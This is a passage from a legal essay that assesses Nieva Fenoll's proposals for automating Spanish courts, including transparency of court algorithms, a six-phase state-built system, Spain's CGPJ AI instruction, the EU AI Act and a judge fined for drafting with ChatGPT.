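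The Tribunal Supremo reversed the lower courts and treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. The ruling supports the demand for disclosure, but the case also exposes a weakness in Nieva Fenoll's reply to the intellectual property objection. He assumed that a public owner would not raise it, and here a ministry did. Public ownership therefore needs to be combined with a legal duty to disclose. The security objection is also stronger than the national security objection he dismisses, because publishing code can help attackers even when the justice system has nothing to hide.

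The BOSCO case concerned an administrative benefit, and Civio relied on transparency law, not on a defendant's rights. The ruling therefore does not establish that a party may inspect a program used by a court. A defendant would have a strong argument by analogy, since prison is more serious than an electricity discount. But a defendant would need an answer quickly, whereas Civio won almost seven years after filing its complaint in November 2018.

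### The limits of published code

As a fallback, Civio asked for the part of the code that takes the decision, so that it could check whether the program applied the legal conditions. This check works when people have written the program's rules. In *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*, Quintana Carretero, the reporting judge in the BOSCO case, distinguishes such programs from those that learn from data. He notes that with deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers, it is hard to understand how each piece of data affects a prediction.

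The code of a trained model describes how it learns and calculates, but what it has learned is stored in a huge set of numbers, where a lawyer cannot look up how much an arrest counts. To contest a result, the defence needs the exact version of the model the court used, its error rates, and the ability to run it on altered versions of the case file. Nieva Fenoll's demand for technical review can be read broadly enough to include all this, but "declassifying the algorithm" is too narrow a description of what the defence needs.

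Nieva Fenoll is pessimistic about such reviews when private companies run the system. He writes that even insiders sometimes struggle to follow how an algorithm develops, and that practically no outsider can. But a defendant is also an outsider to a state-owned system, so the same difficulty applies there.

Reviewing an algorithm also costs money. In the automated court, Nieva Fenoll expects the parties to be fully equal on paper, but their economic means to decide who can hire "a good algorithm reviewer". A bank could pay experts to test thousands of variations of a loan dispute, which the borrower could not afford. Publishing the algorithm helps a little, because one review by a university or a foundation like Civio can serve everyone who faces the same tool. But that review would not show whether the program misread one borrower's payment records. The borrower would need an expert to examine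 the file, and legal aid would have to pay for one.

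## Safeguards before courts use AI

Nieva Fenoll wants the state to control how software is configured before any court uses it, because whoever configures it may in effect decide the case. An expert who later examines the program on behalf of one borrower can only react to choices that someone else made long before.

The first is the case-law search engine, which Nieva Fenoll discusses in the 2022 article on rights. Suppose courts have read an insurance clause one way in ninety judgments and the other way in ten, and the program ranks judgments by how often later ones cite them. The first page of results will probably show only the majority view. Judges who read that page will follow the majority and cite its judgments, which then rise higher in the ranking. After some years the minority view will have practically disappeared, although no court refuted it and nobody meant to suppress it.

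The other example, from the 2023 article, is deliberate manipulation. Nieva Fenoll imagines an executive at a large company that controls the software for evictions and wants to corner the housing market. The software slows evictions. Small landlords who can no longer earn money from renting sell, prices fall, and the company buys. Once it has no rivals, it sets rents and prices as it likes and makes evictions fast again. In his similar example about unpaid debts, a company with plenty of cash lets payment claims drag on until its smaller competitors fail.

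Every judgment in the eviction story could be legally correct, so an audit that only checked for wrong rulings would find nothing. Court statistics would show the delay but not its cause. Nieva Fenoll notes that the courts already work badly because politicians neglect them, which would give the company an easy excuse. He offers no real case of such manipulation, and his scenario requires a company with enormous reach. A supplier that also sells software to large landlords would have a milder form of the same conflict of interest.

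### The six phases

Nieva Fenoll concludes that states must urgently build the courts' software themselves. His 2023 plan has six phases.

Nieva Fenoll proposes that the state first hire mathematicians, computer scientists and telecommunications engineers, and perhaps sociologists and psychologists. It would check their personalities as well as their qualifications, because a fanatic in the team could build an ideology into every judgment. These employees would have the same guarantees of independence and objectivity as judges, since they would be automating judges' work and in some matters replacing them. In the article on the technological halt, Nieva Fenoll had also asked for lawyers with firm democratic values to work beside the programmers, and for strict democratic control over how the state selects both groups.

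Comparing engineers with judges is useful, but the safeguards for judges are hard to apply to engineers. A judge who rents out flats can hand a case against a tenant she knows to a colleague, but an engineer who rents out flats writes the eviction rules for everyone, so the state would have to check for conflicts of interest before assigning the work. Vetting engineers' personalities is even riskier. Nieva Fenoll complains in the same article that political parties place loyalists in the highest courts, and those parties could decide that an engineer with inconvenient opinions is a fanatic.

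In the next phase, the state must decide which simple matters the software will handle almost entirely alone and which other areas it will have some role in. Nieva Fenoll's main candidates for these other areas are the enforcement of money judgments outside criminal law, interim measures (temporary orders made before the final judgment), evidence, and the drafting of a judgment's legal reasoning.

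Parliament then approves these aims in a law, which needs a broad majority because the software can seriously harm fundamental rights, above all the right of defence. The law must specify exactly in which procedures a machine replaces the judge and in which it never may. It must also regulate how the state recruits the staff and provide for periodic outside checks on their work.

This third phase does the most to address the danger he describes. A programmer can slow evictions by changing a setting, while a legislature, which may have good reasons to slow them, has to vote in public, and voters can object. The law would need to cover such settings too, for instance by fixing time limits for each step and requiring the state to publish how long cases take.

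The remaining phases are collecting data from judges through questionnaires, building the application without the shortcut of predictive drafting, and declassifying the algorithms.

### Keeping the system public

Nieva Fenoll also proposes a ban on privatising the finished system. He expects governments to tire of paying for its maintenance and hand it to a company, as some have done with postal, energy and health services. He thinks this would amount to letting a company train and select judges.

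He also sees privatisation as continuing a campaign by large companies to move disputes out of court and into arbitration and mediation. There, a company can influence who decides, and the customer has far fewer resources. He mentions the dispute services that Meta and eBay run for their users, in which the company is both a party and the judge or mediator.

Public ownership removes the profit motive but leaves the government in charge of the program. In 2022 Nieva Fenoll warned that full automation would impose the government's policies on judges, since the government usually pays for the technology. A minister who wanted fewer evictions before an election could slow them as easily as the executive in Nieva Fenoll's example. In 2023 he granted that Orwell's Big Brother was a state, but replied that democracies have the means to prevent one. They can do so only if someone outside the ministry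 can inspect the system. He relies on outside checks to control the public staff he proposes, though he considers such checks nearly useless against a company. Public auditors may well get better access than a company's customers, but a ban on privatisation does not guarantee it.

### What a machine may do alone

The plan divides the work between automation and assistance. It automates uncontested debt and eviction cases and most steps in enforcing a money judgment, subject to the alerts and the judge's power to halt a case.

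For interim measures, evidence and legal reasoning, Nieva Fenoll says the program may only assist. It can remind the judge of the Daubert criteria, which US courts use to test whether expert evidence is scientifically sound, or of the points psychologists check when they analyse a statement. It must not produce an assessment that the judge can copy. This rule is hard to reconcile with including legal drafting among the assisted tasks, because a drafting tool normally produces text to copy. He probably means that the program may supply case law and possible arguments, while the judge still chooses between them.

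Suppose a landlord claims €2,400 in unpaid rent and wants her flat back. She uploads the lease and her bank statements. The program checks that they match the claim and sends the tenant a notice with a simple reply form.

If the tenant doesn't reply, the program orders the eviction. But the notice may have come back undelivered because the tenant is in hospital. An alert for missing proof of delivery would stop the case and send it to a judge. Without that alert, the program would treat the silence as agreement, and the judge, who could halt the case, would have no reason to open the file. The law should therefore list the alerts the program must have. Judges could also read a random sample of the unopposed cases to find problems nobody had foreseen.

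If the tenant replies that she paid in cash and that a friend saw her do it, a judge takes over. The program can prompt the judge to ask how the friend remembers the date, whether he has a reason to help her, and whether she withdrew the money that day. It does not score the friend's credibility. The landlord might also ask the court to freeze the tenant's bank account until the judgment. The program could list the relevant factors, but the judge would have to weigh them.

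If the landlord wins, the program resumes and searches the registers for the tenant's property. It leaves out whatever the law protects from seizure and looks for the asset that would pay the debt with the least harm to her. If it selects a car and her brother says the car is his, the program stops again and a judge decides who owns it.

The same eviction has now moved between the program and the judge several times, so a law that only listed types of procedure, such as "evictions", would be too crude. The law would have to specify which steps the program may take alone and which events return the case to a judge.

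### The Estonian example

In the 2022 article on the technological halt, Nieva Fenoll described Estonia as having already automated some judging. He called the experience somewhat disappointing because the system covered only claims of up to €7,000 and had proved unable to handle unusual cases. His source was an article from an Australian university's news service.

Estonia had no such system. In February 2022, the Estonian Ministry of Justice published *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, which called a 2019 *Wired* article about an Estonian "robot judge" misleading and said the public sector had never had such a project or even the ambition. The correction came out about three months before Nieva Fenoll's article. He had consulted most of the article's cited web pages in December 2021. The law firm Ellex also reports in *Robot judge* that Estonia uses no AI judges.

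His claim that automated judging had failed in unusual cases therefore has no evidence behind it, though it may still be true. The ministry's actual plans fit his proposals better than the robot judge did. The ministry wanted to automate payment orders. These make up about half of Estonia's civil cases, and one department of one courthouse handles them. Court officials already used software for this that tracked deadlines and generated and sent the documents, which needed no signatures. Staff still checked some details by hand, including debtors' addresses. The ministry was using machine learning only to transcribe hearings and to remove names from judgments.

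### More automation, or none

Nieva Fenoll counts José Bonet Navarro's 2018 article, *La tutela judicial de los derechos no humanos* ("The judicial protection of non-human rights"), among the first studies of the subject. Bonet Navarro would let machines decide more as technology improves. The best argument for this position is that a fixed limit ties the courts to an old opinion of what software can do. If a program resolved contested tenancy disputes as well as experienced judges in blind comparisons, a tenant facing a two-year wait for a hearing might sensibly prefer a decision next week, with the right to take it to a human judge. Nieva Fenoll himself considers undue delay a breach of the right of defence.

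Nieva Fenoll could answer that his limit is ethical and does not depend on how good the machine is. The blind comparison gives this answer some support. Experienced judges disagree about contested cases, so somebody would have to choose whose answers the program should match, and that choice would be just as political with better technology. But as the technology improves, courts lose more by refusing automation, and he says little about that loss outside the repetitive cases.

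Other lawyers would reserve all judging to humans. In a bulletin written with colleagues, the judge Montalbán Losada starts from article 117 of the Spanish Constitution, which gives the power to judge exclusively to the courts. He worries less about a machine issuing judgments than about judges signing judgments that are less and less their own, because a program has already selected the sources and ordered the arguments. His colleague Piñeiro Vilas wants judicial independence to include "cognitive independence", a judge's real ability to form her own view, understand why a program recommends something, and reject the recommendation.

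Supporters of this position have a good argument against automating even unopposed debt claims. In 2012, in a Spanish case about a bank loan, the EU's Court of Justice held that courts handling payment orders must be able to check consumer contracts for unfair terms even when the consumer has not objected. Whether a term is unfair is often a matter of judgment, so the claims that Nieva Fenoll considers nearly identical may involve a question that neither party has raised.

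Requiring a human does not guarantee that anyone considers that question. A judge who signs two hundred unopposed orders in a morning protects debtors less than a program that stops whenever it finds an unusual interest rate. Nieva Fenoll's scheme is better than a human signature given as a formality, provided that the program flags issues the court must check on its own as well as the parties' objections.

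### The rules now

Spain already has a legal framework for automated and assisted court actions, but it is not the kind of law Nieva Fenoll asked for. It comes from Royal Decree-law 6/2023, which the government issued in December 2023 as an urgent measure. Congress has to ratify such a decree, but an ordinary majority is enough.

The General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) sets out the rules for judges in its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Judges may use AI to find legal information, organise files and prepare summaries or internal notes. They may not let it replace them in making decisions, assessing facts or evidence, or interpreting and applying the law. They may not use it to profile people or assess risk unless legislation expressly allows this.

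The instruction is stricter than Nieva Fenoll about replacing people with AI, since it makes no exception for repetitive cases. But it covers only judges. In Spain a court clerk normally closes an unopposed payment order, so the instruction may still allow the automation Nieva Fenoll has in mind.

It is more permissive about assistance, allowing a judge to ask an official tool to draft an entire judgment. Such a draft is the ready-made assessment that Nieva Fenoll wanted to keep from judges. The tool may generate the draft only when the judge wants one, and the judge must be free to change all of it. The judge must also review it personally, completely and critically, and remains solely responsible for the result. Several administrations are developing tools that draft judgments, including one for the commercial courts.

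The instruction limits judges to systems that the justice administrations or the CGPJ provide. An administration can provide a system that it bought from a company, so the instruction does not ban private suppliers. Judges may use other tools to study material from open sources, but may never enter case data into those tools.

Nieva Fenoll wanted to make the programmers independent. Spain instead lets governments supply the software and has the General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) audit it. A government bill from March 2025 would also make the CGPJ's data-protection directorate the supervisor of high-risk court AI under EU law. This arrangement separates the software's supplier from its auditor more clearly than his plan does. It will work only if the council has enough engineers to understand the software it audits.

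The instruction does not require judges to tell the parties that software drafted a judgment, or to give them access to the draft. In November 2026, lawyers in the El Derecho forum *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales* were still discussing the lack of a clear procedural framework for AI.

The instruction and Nieva Fenoll's plan overlap on human control. Both refer to the Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter on AI in courts, which is a more obvious source of the overlap than his work. The instruction does not cite him, and the overlap is not evidence that he influenced it.

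### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classes software as high-risk if a court uses it to help research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. This may include some case-law search engines, though an exception for preparatory tasks could exclude others. The category also covers similar tools in out-of-court dispute resolution, where Nieva Fenoll fears that companies act as judges in their own cases. Tools used in law enforcement to assess the reliability of evidence or the risk of reoffending are high-risk under a separate heading.

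The Act allows high-risk tools under conditions. The maker must design such a tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. This resembles Nieva Fenoll's power to halt a case. Under the Act's preamble, the final decision must remain human, but none of the articles prohibits automated judgments outright.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Nieva Fenoll demands more disclosure than this. The burglary defendant could learn that his risk score counted against him, but perhaps not how many points the program added for each arrest.

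Most of these protections are not yet in force for courts. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amending regulation on 24 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for court tools. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act but applies only to high-risk systems, so lawyers can dispute whether anyone can use it before then.

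### The fine for using ChatGPT

The CGPJ relied on much older rules in the disciplinary case over whether a judge had used AI as support or as a partial substitute. The OECD's *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence* (April 2026) records a fine of €1,000. According to The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026), the provincial court judge had put case material into ChatGPT and presented the resulting draft to his colleagues as his own analysis.

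The legal ground was article 418.8 of the Organic Law of the Judiciary, which makes it a serious offence for judges to reveal, outside the established judicial channels, facts or data they learn through their work. The provision does not mention AI, as Zol FM points out, and the judge would also have broken it by emailing the file to a friend.

The committee imposed the fine by a majority. It ruled out a heavier penalty for "unacceptable ignorance" in performing judicial duties, while the public prosecutor's office had wanted no penalty. The fine therefore protects the confidentiality of case data but establishes very little about how much of a judgment a machine may write. If the judge had obtained the same draft from an official tool and signed it after a quick look, he would not have revealed case data to an outsider.

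The judge would have violated the instruction's requirement of a complete and critical review. But the instruction creates no penalties and refers to the existing law on judges' liability, so the council would still have to find an offence in that law that covers his conduct. It would also have to discover what had happened, which it could do in this case because the judge had forgotten to delete his exchanges with ChatGPT from the ruling.
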